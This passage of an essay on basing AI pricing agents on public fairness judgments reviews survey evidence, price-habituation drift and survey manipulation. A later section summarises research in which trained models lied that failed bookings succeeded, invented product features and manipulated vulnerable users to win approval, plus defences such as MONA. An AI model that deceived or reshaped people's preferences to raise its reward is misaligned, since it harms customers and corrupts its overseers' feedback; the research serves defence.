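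This rule could forbid some price increases that the public would accept, since a small majority of respondents thought the car dealer could fairly end the discount. But the margin of error for that result is about 9 points, so the survey doesn't establish that most people would agree. The stricter rule is the better choice because an agent can easily invent a list price.

A predictive model needs a further safeguard because it responds to the whole description, not only to the reference price. A separate program could rewrite each proposed action in a standard form before the model rates it. The form might give the price customers have been paying, the new price, the change in the seller's costs and who keeps the extra money. It might also leave out words such as "discount", "surcharge" and "bonus". Developers could then check that the model gives the same rating to two descriptions of the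 same transaction.

Somebody still has to choose what goes on the form. The model can learn to treat a caregiver more leniently than a wholesaler only if the form includes the seller's size. The survey answers can't settle whether to include it, because they show that people respond to a seller's size but not whether they are right to.

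## How the judgments change over time

The firm could survey 1,000 people in Shenyang to learn what they think this winter, but its agent might still be using the answers five winters later. The agent needs newer data if people have changed their minds for reasons unrelated to the prices that agents charge. But if people have only got used to those prices, newer data could lead the agent to treat the prices as fair just because they are familiar.

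### The same questions in Moscow and New York

The best repeated measurement comes from two surveys in Moscow and New York. In *Popular Attitudes toward Free Markets*, Shiller, Boycko and Korobov (1991) compared random samples of people in the two cities using identical telephone interviews in May 1990, which included a question about holiday flowers that Habibi and others later borrowed. In *Popular Attitudes towards Markets and Democracy*, Boycko and Shiller (2016) asked new samples in both cities the same questions in the same order in November 2015. The table shows the percentage of those with an opinion who gave each answer.

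| Answer | Moscow 1990 (137 people) | Moscow 2015 (301) | New York 1990 (120) | New York 2015 (300) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is unfair for sellers to raise flower prices on a holiday | 66 | 67 | 68 | 55 |
| It is unfair for a factory to raise a table's price by a tenth because demand is high | 66 | 68 | 70 | 57 |
| The factory should not have the right to do this | 43 | 53 | 41 | 35 |
| The government should limit flower prices, even if this causes a shortage | 54 | 43 | 28 | 22 |

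Muscovites in 2015 judged both price rises almost exactly as Muscovites had in 1990, although a market economy had since replaced the planned one. The share of the Moscow sample working for a private business had risen from 2 percent to 42 percent. New Yorkers became 13 points more tolerant on each question.

These samples are small, so the fall in New York on the question about flowers could be anywhere from about 3 to 23 points, and opinion in Moscow could have moved by up to ten points without the surveys detecting it. The people interviewed in 2015 were also better educated. When Boycko and Shiller adjusted for education, age, sex and similar factors, the fall on flowers was still statistically significant, but the equally large fall on the question about tables was not. Two surveys also can't show when opinion changed, or whether it has changed again since.

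A majority objected to both price rises in both cities and both years, so a rule forbidding what more than half of people object to would have ruled them out every time. A two-thirds threshold would have been less stable. By 2015 it would have allowed the New York florist to raise prices, and it would have stopped the Moscow florist if the share objecting had been one percentage point higher.

People's beliefs about why prices rise changed much more than their judgments of fairness. The surveys asked what would probably be to blame if the world price of coffee jumped by 30 percent. In Moscow, 32 percent of respondents chose speculators in 1990 and 54 percent did in 2015. In New York, the share fell from 51 to 33 percent. Muscovites thus became far more suspicious of price rises in general but did not judge the florist any more harshly.

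### Unfair, but within the firm's rights

The same surveys show why a value specification should distinguish between the judgments "unfair", "the firm has no right to do it" and "the state should stop it". In New York in 2015, 57 percent of respondents thought the factory's price rise was unfair, but only 35 percent would have denied it the right to raise the price. At least a fifth of respondents therefore thought the factory had a right to do something they considered unfair.

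The answers to the three questions also changed in different ways. In Moscow, opinion on fairness hardly moved, the share who would deny the factory the right to raise its price rose by 10 points, and support for limits on flower prices fell by 11 points (not statistically significant). Suppose three agents in Moscow each follow the answers to one of these questions, with a threshold of half. The agent that follows the fairness answers is not allowed to raise prices in either year. The agent that follows the answers about rights is allowed to raise them only in 1990, and the agent that follows the answers about state limits only in 2015.

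An agent meant to avoid unfair prices needs people's answers about fairness. Their answers about rights would suit a looser rule, under which a firm may do things people dislike but consider its own business. Their answers about limits are mainly useful to lawmakers. The scale in the original Canadian surveys may blur fairness and rights, because someone who thinks a price rise is unfair but within the shop's rights could reasonably call it "acceptable". Asking about each separately would be better, as Buccafusco and colleagues did for fairness and state action. About three fifths of their respondents wanted the government to do nothing about a supermarket that raised the price of hand sanitiser by a third.

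### Whether people come to accept what they once called unfair

Kahneman and colleagues argued that people tend to accept an arrangement once it has lasted long enough, if only because alternatives stop occurring to them. Terms that seemed unfair at first can then become the reference transaction. If a shop raises the price of its shovels from $15 to $20 and keeps it there for three years, customers stop comparing it with the old price and no longer feel that they are losing $5. They would still object to $25, but they would measure that increase from $20.

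As evidence, Kahneman and colleagues reported that people's views of what fairness requires resembled their guesses about what firms would do. The resemblance was loose in the gardener question, where 49 percent expected a gardener whose business was doing well to try to cut his labour costs, about twice the share who thought this fair. The resemblance also doesn't show whether the views or the firms' behaviour came first, because firms may follow public opinion as well as shape it.

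Muscovites objected to higher holiday flower prices just as much after another 25 years of them, even though they were told in the question that prices usually go up. This doesn't contradict the theory, which is about prices that stay up. Flower prices come down again after each holiday, so the ordinary price remains the obvious reference.

Herz and Taubinsky (2018), in *What Makes a Price Fair?*, tested with money at stake whether people's experience in a market changes what they consider fair. In their main experiment, 150 people, mostly students in Zurich, spent 15 rounds in one of two markets for dividing 100 chips. In one market, two proposers competed for one responder and offered the responder 78 chips on average. In the other, two responders competed for one proposer, whose offers averaged 31 chips. Everyone then played 15 rounds without competition, with one proposer and one responder.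 The proposer offered a division, the responder stated the fewest chips she would accept, and both got nothing if the offer was lower.

In the first of these rounds, responders from the generous market demanded 49 chips on average, and those from the stingy market demanded 36. The gap shrank by about half over the 15 rounds. The amount responders demanded therefore depended on what they were used to, and it began to change again when their circumstances changed.

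Herz and Taubinsky could not tell whether people's idea of a fair share had changed or only how much they minded an unfair one. Their results fit a model in which people from the stingy market felt entitled to about 40 percent of the money and those from the generous market to about 60 percent. The results fit equally well if everybody still thought an even split was fair, but people from the stingy market minded about half as much when they got less. For the evidence version of the proposal, it is enough to know that resentment has faded. The difference matters for the limit version, because people who have stopped minding an unfair price may still call it unfair in a survey.

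Two further experiments separated the effect of what people had seen from the effect of what they had earned. In one, participants swapped roles between the two stages, and in the other, everybody saw the average offers in both markets. Between half and three quarters of the effect came from the offers people had seen. If the same is true of shopping, an agent's prices can change what seems normal even to people who never pay them. But the participants were students bargaining with strangers over money from the experimenters, so the size of the effect in shops could be quite different.

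### Airlines, hotels and ride-hailing

Airlines varied their prices with demand before hotels did, so airline customers had longer to get used to it. For *Perceived Fairness of Yield Management* (1994), Kimes left questionnaires in the rooms of a hotel in Ithaca, New York, in late 1992, and 118 guests returned them. About half the questionnaires described airlines, and half described hotels doing the same things. Guests rated each practice from 1 (highly acceptable) to 7 (highly unacceptable). An advertised policy of charging 10 percent more for late bookings scored 3.0 for airlines and 4.3 for hotels. Kimes thought that customers saw the airlines' practices as usual, though perhaps not as just.

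In 2001 Kimes and Breffni Noone repeated five of the questions at the same hotel. They no longer found a significant difference between the two industries on any of them, and suggested that guests had become accustomed to variable hotel prices. But only 27 people answered about hotels and 38 about airlines, so the study could have missed a sizeable difference. The average rating of the advertised surcharge improved from 3.7 to 2.9, while three of the five practices scored about the same as before. Respondents still found it unacceptable, at 5.9, to give discounts only to customers who pushed for them, even though many hotels did this.

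A Brazilian study fits the familiarity explanation less well. Fernandes, Sancovschi and Gomes (2017), in *Percepções sobre a Justiça do Yield Management*, found that university students accepted variable prices more readily than the American guests had in either year. The students also judged the practice about the same in hotels and airlines, although it does not seem to have been widespread in Brazilian hotels. Students may be more lenient than hotel guests, but that wouldn't explain why they judged the two industries alike.

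Hospitality Technology's *Can Direct Hotel Room Pricing Policy Explanations Strengthen Guest Loyalty* describes research by Taylor and Kimes in which familiarity was the largest factor in how fair people found hotel pricing. Familiarity may not be the cause, since people who know the system well are probably also better at finding low rates. Some customers may never adapt. Palmer and McMahon‐Beattie (2008), in *Variable pricing through revenue management*, studied trust over time and concluded that some groups will happily follow a company's pricing rules, while others may not understand the rules and may come to distrust the company.

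Nobody seems to have asked the same question about ride-hailing fares repeatedly. New York made its agreement with Uber about emergency fares in 2014, so Americans have had more than a decade to get used to surge pricing. In Consumer Reports' 2026 survey, 41 percent still wanted fares to stay the same regardless of demand. Without an earlier figure, we can't tell whether opposition has fallen.

### What inflation may have changed

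The inflation that began in 2021 should have been a good test of whether people get used to higher prices. But the New York, Moscow and American shovel surveys all predate it, and no one appears to have repeated their questions since. Recent polls on personalised pricing cover different practices, so they can't substitute for repeating those surveys.

Inflation wiped out Russians' savings soon after the 1990 Moscow survey, yet the share who objected to higher flower prices was only one percentage point higher in 2015. This is indirect evidence that the milder inflation after 2021 may also have left people's views of demand-driven price increases much as they were. It could still have changed the price they think of as normal, which the flower question doesn't measure.

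### When agents set the prices people get used to

Stable principles therefore give buyers limited protection if the reference price moves. People could keep objecting to demand-driven increases for decades while forgetting what they used to pay. An agent that sets prices every day influences which prices people are used to, and then uses their judgments of fairness to decide how much it may charge next.

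As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose buyers tolerate any price up to 2 percent above their reference, and each month the reference moves halfway to the price they have just paid. An agent always charges the most they will tolerate. The shovel's reference price starts at $15, so the agent charges $15.30 in the first month. The reference then moves to $15.15, which allows a price of about $15.45 in the second month. Both the price and the reference grow by 1 percent a month, or about 12.7 percent a year, although buyers never judge any increase unfair. In the 28th month the price passes $20, the price that most Canadians called unfair after the snowstorm.

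More generally, if buyers tolerate prices up to a share *τ* above the reference, and the reference closes a share *s* of the gap each month, prices grow by *τ* × *s* a month. An agent that reprices daily can raise prices faster, because it can keep the price 2 percent above the reference all month instead of letting the gap narrow. Under the same assumptions, its prices would rise by about 18 percent a year.

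This drift happens even when costs never change, unlike the reference-price loophole described earlier, which depended on costs rising and falling. The agent doesn't have to intend it, either. An agent that deliberately tried to shift opinion would be a separate problem.

Real buyers might stop the drift much sooner. Nobody has measured a 2 percent tolerance, and respondents objected to the grocery chain's 5 percent difference about as much as to its 15 percent one. Many people would also notice that shovels cost less elsewhere, though this would limit the drift less when competing shops use similar agents, because their prices would rise together. According to Kahneman and colleagues, people also object less to an unjustified increase when competitors have already raised their prices.

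### Fixed baselines, new surveys and caps

The most direct remedy is for a person to fix the reference price on a set date, which is also needed to close the earlier loophole. If costs don't change, the shovel then stays at about $15 even if people get used to higher prices.

A fixed baseline also preserves anything unusual about prices on the date it was set. Buccafusco and colleagues note that under California's price-gouging law, a shop that sold hand sanitiser for $3 before an emergency may not raise the price to $4, while a shop that already charged $5 may keep charging it. Inflation also reduces the value of a profit fixed in dollars. If the rule protects a profit of $5 per shovel and other prices rise by 3 percent a year, after ten years that profit will buy only what $3.72 buys now.

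The baseline also stays the same when norms change for good reasons. In the pandemic survey, fewer than a fifth of respondents thought it unfair to raise the price of sanitiser by a third if the extra money paid for workers' leave. A rule written before anyone had considered this case would forbid the increase, and the workers would lose that money.

New surveys can detect such changes, and Buccafusco and colleagues recommend revisiting old results periodically. But gradual change can take years to detect. Opinion in New York moved by about half a point a year, and at that rate two surveys of 1,000 people each would have to be about eight years apart to detect a change reliably. In that time, the drift in the illustration would raise the price of a shovel from $15 to about $40.

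Repeating a question word for word can also mislead. Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, found that some details in a 1993 experiment no longer had the same appeal when other researchers reused them decades later. The shovel question has a similar weakness. Consumer prices more than doubled between 1985 and 2020, so an extra $5 mattered less. Boycko and Shiller avoided this problem by adjusting the price of the table for inflation.

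More seriously, respondents to a new survey can approve the drift that the survey was meant to catch. If the shop now charges $19 and respondents are asked about a rise to $19.38, they may accept it. They should instead be asked to judge the whole change, from $15 at the last review to $19.38 now, with no increase in costs.

A cap on cumulative change works between surveys. Suppose that, unless costs rise, the agent may never charge more than 5 percent above its price twelve months earlier. In the illustration, it would reach the limit of $15.75 in the fourth month and have to wait. But the limit would rise every year, so the shovel could still reach $20 in the sixth year. The cap also makes price cuts risky for the firm. A shop that cut its shovel price to $12 in a poor winter would need until the fifth year to get back to $15, so its agent might not cut the price at all. And if the public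 came to accept a much higher price for a good reason, the shop would have to wait years to charge it.

It is probably best to use a fixed baseline that a person reviews every few years, with a cap on how much one review can raise it. The reviewer should survey both the agent's customers and people in places where no agent sets the price. If both groups have become more tolerant, people may really have changed their minds. If only the agent's customers have, they have more likely got used to its prices, and the baseline should not change. This comparison will sometimes be wrong, because people can also learn from experience. For example, passengers who live with surge fares may discover that higher fares bring out more drivers. The firm would then be holding fares down even though its customers had a good reason to accept higher ones.

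## How firms, respondents and AI systems could manipulate the judgments

Gradual price rises can change what people consider fair without anybody intending it. Firms, campaigners and AI agents can also try to change these judgments deliberately, by influencing customers or the surveys that measure their views.

### What sellers tell customers and what they hide

Kahneman and colleagues observed in their 1986 paper that firms have an incentive to frame their terms to appear fair. They expected shops to cut prices mostly through discounts rather than lower list prices, because discounts are easier to withdraw. An agent can go further and invent the list price, as with the shovel label in October.

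Claims about costs are probably just as useful to a seller. In the cash machine study, twice as many people called the surcharge fair when higher costs justified it. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) also cites research in which consumers accepted price changes more readily when they came with an explanation. The explanation doesn't have to be true, as long as customers believe it. If the hardware shop's agent says the wholesaler charged an extra $5 per shovel, buyers can't check the invoice. A separate program could check the claim against the invoice before the agent sends the message, but nobody appears to have tested this with a pricing agent.

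A seller that charges people different prices can make those prices hard to compare. *Price fairness and strategic obfuscation* (Allender, Liaukonyte and colleagues, 2021) studied this with a formal model and an experiment. When buyers could see what others paid, those who paid more resented it, and the seller had to make up for this with lower prices. Hiding the prices reduced the resentment and let the seller charge more. According to the model, this can be profitable even if buyers know what the seller is doing. But buyers who can't compare prices care more about the seller's profit margin, which limits the gain.

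Competition doesn't necessarily stop firms from hiding unfavourable features of their products. *Obfuscation in Competitive Markets* found that sellers in experimental markets made such features less visible, and that buyers persistently failed to find the best product. Buyers did avoid products with extras that added complexity but no value.

Hiding prices affects complaints much more than survey answers, because a vignette tells respondents what the shop concealed from its customers.

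### How far AI persuasion changes people's minds

Agents that talk to customers can also try to persuade them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. In the table, detection accuracy is the share of the books people named as promoted that were sponsored, with zero for anyone who noticed no promotion.

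| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Placed them near the top of search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Had a chatbot list them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Had a chatbot argue for them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Had a chatbot argue for them and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The warning and labels, which regulators would probably try first as a defence, made no statistically significant difference to what people chose. Persuaded customers were about as likely as the others to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. In the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot, the share who kept their book fell by only about 5 percentage points after the researchers revealed which books were sponsored.

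Conversations with AI systems can shift political opinions, which, like judgments of fair pricing, concern what people think should happen. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with language models instructed to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would have moved them by an estimated 15.9 points.

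Models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, and tailoring arguments to the individual added less than a point. On average, about 16 percent of the models' claims were inaccurate, and under the most persuasive combination nearly 30 percent were. In one experiment, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained after a month.

These experiments paid people to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in ordinary use. They gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot. For some participants, the chatbot covertly added arguments against their view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally over eight weeks. This changed support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about one percentage point, which was not statistically significant. Among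 people who had used an unmodified chatbot, a single openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study changed support by 21 points.

The hidden campaign had so little effect partly because the subject rarely came up. Forty percent of the participants assigned to it never saw the policy mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage economic conversations. A shop's agent has an easier task because a customer who asks why a shovel costs $20 has already raised the subject. But few customers will spend nine minutes discussing a shovel, and nobody seems to have measured whether such conversations change fairness judgments.

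If a conversation with an openly persuasive agent also moved those judgments by 21 points, and every survey respondent had one, the share who object to the shovel price would fall from 82 to 61 percent, still a majority. If only a quarter of respondents had one, the share would fall by about 5 points, which would change the verdict only in close cases.

A seller can change customers' opinions without manipulating them, as when a shop shows them a genuine invoice and their judgment becomes better informed. To distinguish this from manipulation, the firm can have people judge the transaction from the records of it alone, without hearing the seller's account.

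### Who answers the questions and who writes them

Surveys can be biased even if nobody misleads the respondents. As Kahneman and colleagues pointed out, a random sample of adults contains many more customers, tenants and employees than shopkeepers, landlords and employers. Most respondents still thought it fair for firms to pass on cost increases in full, so self-interest didn't decide all their answers. But their answers had no effect on real prices, rents or wages. If people knew a survey would set prices at their local shop, some might reject every increase.

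One person in a sample of 1,000 has little influence on the result, and so is less tempted to manipulate it. A consumer group or trade association could have more influence by asking its members to answer a certain way. Random selection is a good defence against this, because an organisation can't add its members to the sample.

A firm that controls how a survey is run can skew the results. It could ask about a $50 shovel before a $20 one to make the second price seem more reasonable, or survey only students. It could also run many small surveys and publish only the most favorable. Suppose 60 percent of the public object to an action. A random sample of 50 people has about a 6 percent chance of showing fewer than half objecting, so a firm that ran twelve such surveys would have about an even chance of getting that result at least once.

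If firms had to register each survey before running it, publishing the questions, the sampling method and all the results would expose most of these tricks. To deal with slanted wording, a retailers' association and a consumer group could each write a version of the same case. Half the respondents would see each version, and a verdict would count only if both versions produced it. The two car questions from 1986 would have failed this test because a majority objected to only one of them, and that is the right result when an agent could otherwise choose the wording. No one appears to have tried this with pricing surveys.

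Some survey answers may come from AI systems. DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025) reproduces the abstract of a study by the political scientist Sean Westwood, who built an AI system that completes surveys. He concludes that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer came from a human. Euronews' *AI poses ‘existential threat’ to polling, mimicking human responses almost perfectly* (2025) reports that, according to the study, people could easily program such systems to push a survey's results in a chosen direction.

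That shows it can happen but doesn't show how often it does. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that completing one survey is much easier than staying in a panel that tracks its members' identities and past behaviour. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies, in which fewer than 1 percent contained text that a human probably hadn't written. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which supplied the American sample for Snir and colleagues in 2020, it was around 16 percent of 400 responses. The flagged answers were poor, so they probably came from old-fashioned scripts rather than chatbots.

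The survey company Prolific paid for that study and supplied the detection tool. *Reply to Westwood* has one author who works for Prolific and another who used to advise it. Westwood notes that outsiders can't test the tool, while Rothschild and colleagues complain that he has withheld his code.

Contamination matters more when the result is close. If 55 percent of real people object to a price and every false respondent approves of it, false respondents would have to make up about 9 percent of the sample to bring the objection rate below half. For the shovel price, with 82 percent objecting, they would have to make up 39 percent. A contamination rate of 1 percent would hardly affect either result, but 16 percent would reverse the closer one.

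Cheap online data is therefore adequate for lopsided cases if the panel is well run. For close cases, or when a firm could gain a lot from the answer, it is worth paying for a random sample of people with verified identities. Verification would also catch human cheats. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes people who buy and sell Mechanical Turk identities to earn money from surveys.

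A firm could also replace respondents with a language model, which costs almost nothing. The model's answers would differ from people's, and they would be very easy to manipulate because whoever writes the model's instructions can choose its political outlook. Verasight, a company that sells surveys, also warns in *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025) that AI agents answer substantive questions differently from people. Models may help find confusing questions before a survey, but they shouldn't supply the judgments.

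### Agents that gain from changing opinion

An agent needs no instruction to manipulate people if it earns a higher reward when they approve of it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, explain this with a model in which a person's preferences can change. Let *θ*ₜ be the person's state of mind at time *t*, and let *R*(*a*ₜ, *θ*ₜ) be the score that a person in that state gives to the system's action *a*ₜ. A system that tries to please people at every moment maximises the sum

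*R*(*a*₀, *θ*₀) + *R*(*a*₁, *θ*₁) + *R*(*a*₂, *θ*₂) + …

The system's actions affect the later values of *θ*, so it can raise the total score by changing the person. In one example, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob gives the first step a score of −100 because he doesn't want to see such material. Once the system has changed him, he gives each further step +100. Over three or more steps, the system gets the highest total by changing Bob, although he would have objected at the start.

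A shop's agent with a monthly approval score has the same incentive. Misleading customers about wholesale costs may annoy them in the first month, but if they come to believe that $20 is fair, every later score will be higher. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls it "preference laundering" when a system's own objectives gradually become its users' preferences.

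Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for such a system and found problems with all of them. Four are particularly relevant to pricing.

| Whose judgments the agent tries to satisfy | Problem |
|---|---|
| Customers' judgments at each moment | It gains by making customers easier to please |
| Customers' judgments before it started | It ignores later changes of mind, including good ones |
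| Customers' judgments at the end | Successful manipulation counts as success |
| The judgments customers would have reached without it | It can't help them reach better ones, and may still have reasons to influence them |

One option is to allow only actions that a person would prefer to inaction in every state of mind. This prevents clearly unwanted influence, but in some examples it leaves the system unable to do anything. Having the system optimize only for near-term results discourages slow campaigns to change people's minds, but it encourages tricks that work immediately and reduce people's trust in the system later.

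Experiments show that models learn to exploit approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small, now old model on ratings from simulated users. The model learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded, because they couldn't see the error and gave better ratings. In another test, where only 2 percent of users were easy to manipulate, the model learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with nearly everybody else.

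A shop would struggle to detect this kind of targeting. If it sent 100 randomly chosen test customers to its agent, the chance that none belonged to the vulnerable 2 percent would be about 13 percent. Williams and colleagues also found that adding safety examples to the training did little. Having another model filter out bad conversations worked better, but it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

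The effect was much smaller in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), which trained two small models to write sales pitches that simulated customers would prefer. Depending on the training method, the share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28 percent to as much as 2.60 percent for one model, and from 0.91 percent to as much as 1.43 percent for the other. The training did make the first model's pitches more attractive to real people, who preferred the trained version in 56 percent of 925 comparisons.

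### Removing the incentive

One defence is to collect ratings only after people have seen a simulated outcome of what they are rating. It has done well in tests, though none of them involved fairness judgments. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping chatbot on ratings that simulated customers gave right after a conversation. Customers' satisfaction rose while the real value of their purchases fell, because the chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When customers rated the chatbot after seeing a simulated outcome of the purchase, both satisfaction and real value improved. A study with human participants also favoured this method.

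For a pricing agent, the equivalent would be to use the firm's own records to show raters the invoice and what other customers paid before asking whether the price was fair.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that removes the incentive for long campaigns. An overseer scores each action by how useful it is likely to be, and training never rewards the agent for what happens later. An agent that spends November complaining to customers about rising costs then gains nothing in training from the higher price it can charge in December. The method prevented multi-step cheating in three small test environments where ordinary training produced it. It doesn't stop an agent from misleading the overseer in a single step. Farquhar and colleagues warn that this becomes more likely if the agent can explain its action before the overseer scores it, which is another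 reason to judge transactions without the seller's account.

The agent also shouldn't write the cases that people rate. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) shows that a model can influence its own training when people choose between answers it has written, because their choices don't reveal what they liked about an answer.

The simplest precaution is to keep approval scores out of the agent's reward, which means giving up the goal version of the proposal. The other two versions still leave some incentive to manipulate opinion. Under the evidence version, an agent that pursues only profit gains from reducing resentment, and persuading customers that a price is fair may cost less than lowering it. Under the limit version, the agent gains from changing opinion if the next survey can loosen its limit. As with unintended drift, the remedy is a fixed limit that a person reviews by comparing the judgments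 of the agent's customers with those of people elsewhere.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how much a system may change a person's preferences, both in one step and in total, compared with how they would have developed under a baseline policy. Between reviews, a firm could make the same comparison between its customers and a comparison group, and stop the agent from discussing its prices if the customers' objection rate fell more than 5 points below the comparison group's. To detect a gap of that size reliably, the firm would need to survey nearly 1,600 people in each group, which a supermarket chain could afford but a hardware shop could not.

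## Whether public judgments should bind a firm's agent

Protecting survey answers from manipulation is only worthwhile if an agent has some reason to follow them. Kahneman and colleagues offered no such reason. They called their approach "purely descriptive", and one of their observations even counts against using the judgments as guidance. People give more weight to money they pay out than to money they forgo by passing up a better alternative. The peanut butter verdict depends on this tendency, which the paper describes as a violation of normative standards.

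### From what people think to what an agent ought to do

That most people think a price rise unfair is a fact about people. Whether it is unfair is a moral question. In the eighteenth century the philosopher David Hume complained that writers slip from claims about what is the case to claims about what ought to be, without explaining the step. For the shovels, the full argument would be:

1. Most people think it unfair to charge $20 after a snowstorm.
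2. A firm's agent ought not to do what most people think unfair.
3. So the agent ought not to charge $20.

A survey can establish the first claim but not the second, because asking people whether they agree with the second would only tell researchers more about public opinion. The goal and limit versions of the proposal need the second claim, or something close to it.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) offers a way to defend the second claim without showing that the majority is right. Developers can only align an AI system with beliefs about value, not with value itself, and reasonable people will keep disagreeing about which are true. Gabriel concludes that the task is to find principles that people with different moral views can accept as fair. Public judgments might then deserve deference because they come from a fair procedure, even if they are sometimes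 mistaken.

### Arguments for deferring to the public

The first argument treats the usual price as part of an implicit contract. In the economic version that Kahneman and colleagues describe, customers enforce the contract by leaving firms that break it. In a moral version, a firm that encourages an expectation owes something to the people who rely on it. If a regular customer could have bought a shovel in October but waited because the shop charges $15 every winter, they can reasonably complain about paying $20.

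This argument doesn't protect a stranger at the shop beside the motorway, who hadn't relied on any expectation about its prices. The shop can also cancel the expectation by putting up a sign in October that says prices rise when it snows. So the argument supports a rule against surprising regular customers, which is much narrower than a rule against whatever most people call unfair.

A second argument is that widely shared judgments are evidence of what is right. Its mathematical form is Condorcet's jury theorem: if voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows. If each person has a 55 percent chance of being right, a majority of 101 people will be right about 84 percent of the time. At 45 percent, the majority will be right only about 16 percent of the time, and adding people lowers that further.

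Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, point out that real voters almost never meet the theorem's conditions. Weaker conditions can be enough, but someone would have to show that they hold. That is doubtful for pricing, because people share mistaken beliefs about costs and profits, so their errors don't cancel out. Jauernig and colleagues also found that judgments of unfairness were associated with zero-sum thinking, the belief that one side of a voluntary deal can gain only if the other loses. But a buyer who pays $20 for a shovel worth $30 to her still gains, although she would gain more at $15.

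A third argument appeals to democracy. Gabriel notes that voting treats people as equals and lets more of them live under rules they have endorsed. Gabriel also notes that their active endorsement can make a principle binding in a way that a good justification alone cannot, but adds that less powerful AI systems may not need this kind of legitimacy. One shop's pricing agent probably doesn't need it, while a system that sets grocery prices for a whole country might. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that private companies whose algorithms hold power over the public need the public's recognition and cannot earn it just by being useful.

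A telephone survey is a poor substitute for a vote, however, because the respondents did not know they were making rules. Many of them would not want to, just as many of the New Yorkers who called the factory's price rise unfair still thought the factory had the right to raise its price. An agent that treats "unfair" as "forbidden" therefore gives the public more authority over firms than many people claim to have.

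Voting can also produce bad norms. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) points out that majorities have endorsed discriminatory norms and that a legitimate process does not guarantee a correct result. Steingrüber and Baum add that any democratic procedure rests on moral assumptions, such as who gets a vote, that someone has to justify first. The firm selling in Toronto and Shenyang had this problem when it had to decide how to weight the two populations.

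The last argument is contractualist, so it bases moral rules on what people could agree to. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) describes such an agreement as one that self-interested people join freely because each expects to be better off. If people can't reach an actual agreement, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) suggests using norms they would hypothetically accept. Gabriel considers the philosopher John Rawls's version, in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or position in society.

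This is the most promising of the four arguments, but it doesn't directly support using the survey results as norms. A survey counts objections, whereas a contractualist also considers how serious each one is. One customer may object to paying $5 more, and another to going home without a shovel. The pricing rule they would both accept depends on who goes without, which the shovel vignette doesn't specify.

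### Ten shovels and twenty buyers

Suppose the shop has ten shovels left and twenty people want one. In the first case, all twenty have similar incomes. Ten of them urgently need to get out in the morning and would pay up to $30, and the other ten would pay up to $18. If the shop keeps the price at $15 and draws lots, about five people from each group get a shovel. If it charges $20, only the ten with urgent needs buy one.

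In the second case, ten well-off buyers would pay up to $22 to save themselves some trouble. Ten poorer buyers need a shovel more but can't afford more than $19. A buyer's gain is the most she would pay minus the price.

| Case | Price | Who gets a shovel | Buyers' total gain | Shop's takings | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar incomes | $15, by lot | 5 urgent, 5 others | $90 | $150 | $240 |
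| Similar incomes | $20 | 10 urgent | $100 | $200 | $300 |
| Unequal incomes | $15, by lot | 5 well-off, 5 poorer | $55 | $150 | $205 |
| Unequal incomes | $20 | 10 well-off | $20 | $200 | $220 |

When incomes are similar, the buyers as a group do better at $20 than at $15, although each of them pays more, because the shovels go to the people who need them most. Someone who didn't know which group she would be in could expect to gain $5 at the higher price and $4.50 at the lower one, so she should agree to the rise. But above $21 the buyers would prefer the lottery at $15, and at $30 they gain nothing. So scarcity can justify a price rise, but not necessarily to the highest price the shop could get.

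When incomes are unequal, the higher price shuts out every poorer buyer. It still produces the larger total gain in dollars, $220 compared with $205 at the lower price. But an extra dollar usually matters more to a person with less money. If it matters three times as much to the poorer buyers, their $20 share of the gain at the lower price counts as $60, and the total at that price rises to $245. The lower price produces the larger weighted total whenever a dollar matters more than 1.75 times as much to the poorer buyers.

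Kominers and Dworczak (2025), in *A Price Theory of Price Gouging*, build a definition on this trade-off. In their model, price gouging occurs when a price below the market-clearing one would increase total welfare. It does so if

*R* + *E* × *G* < 0.

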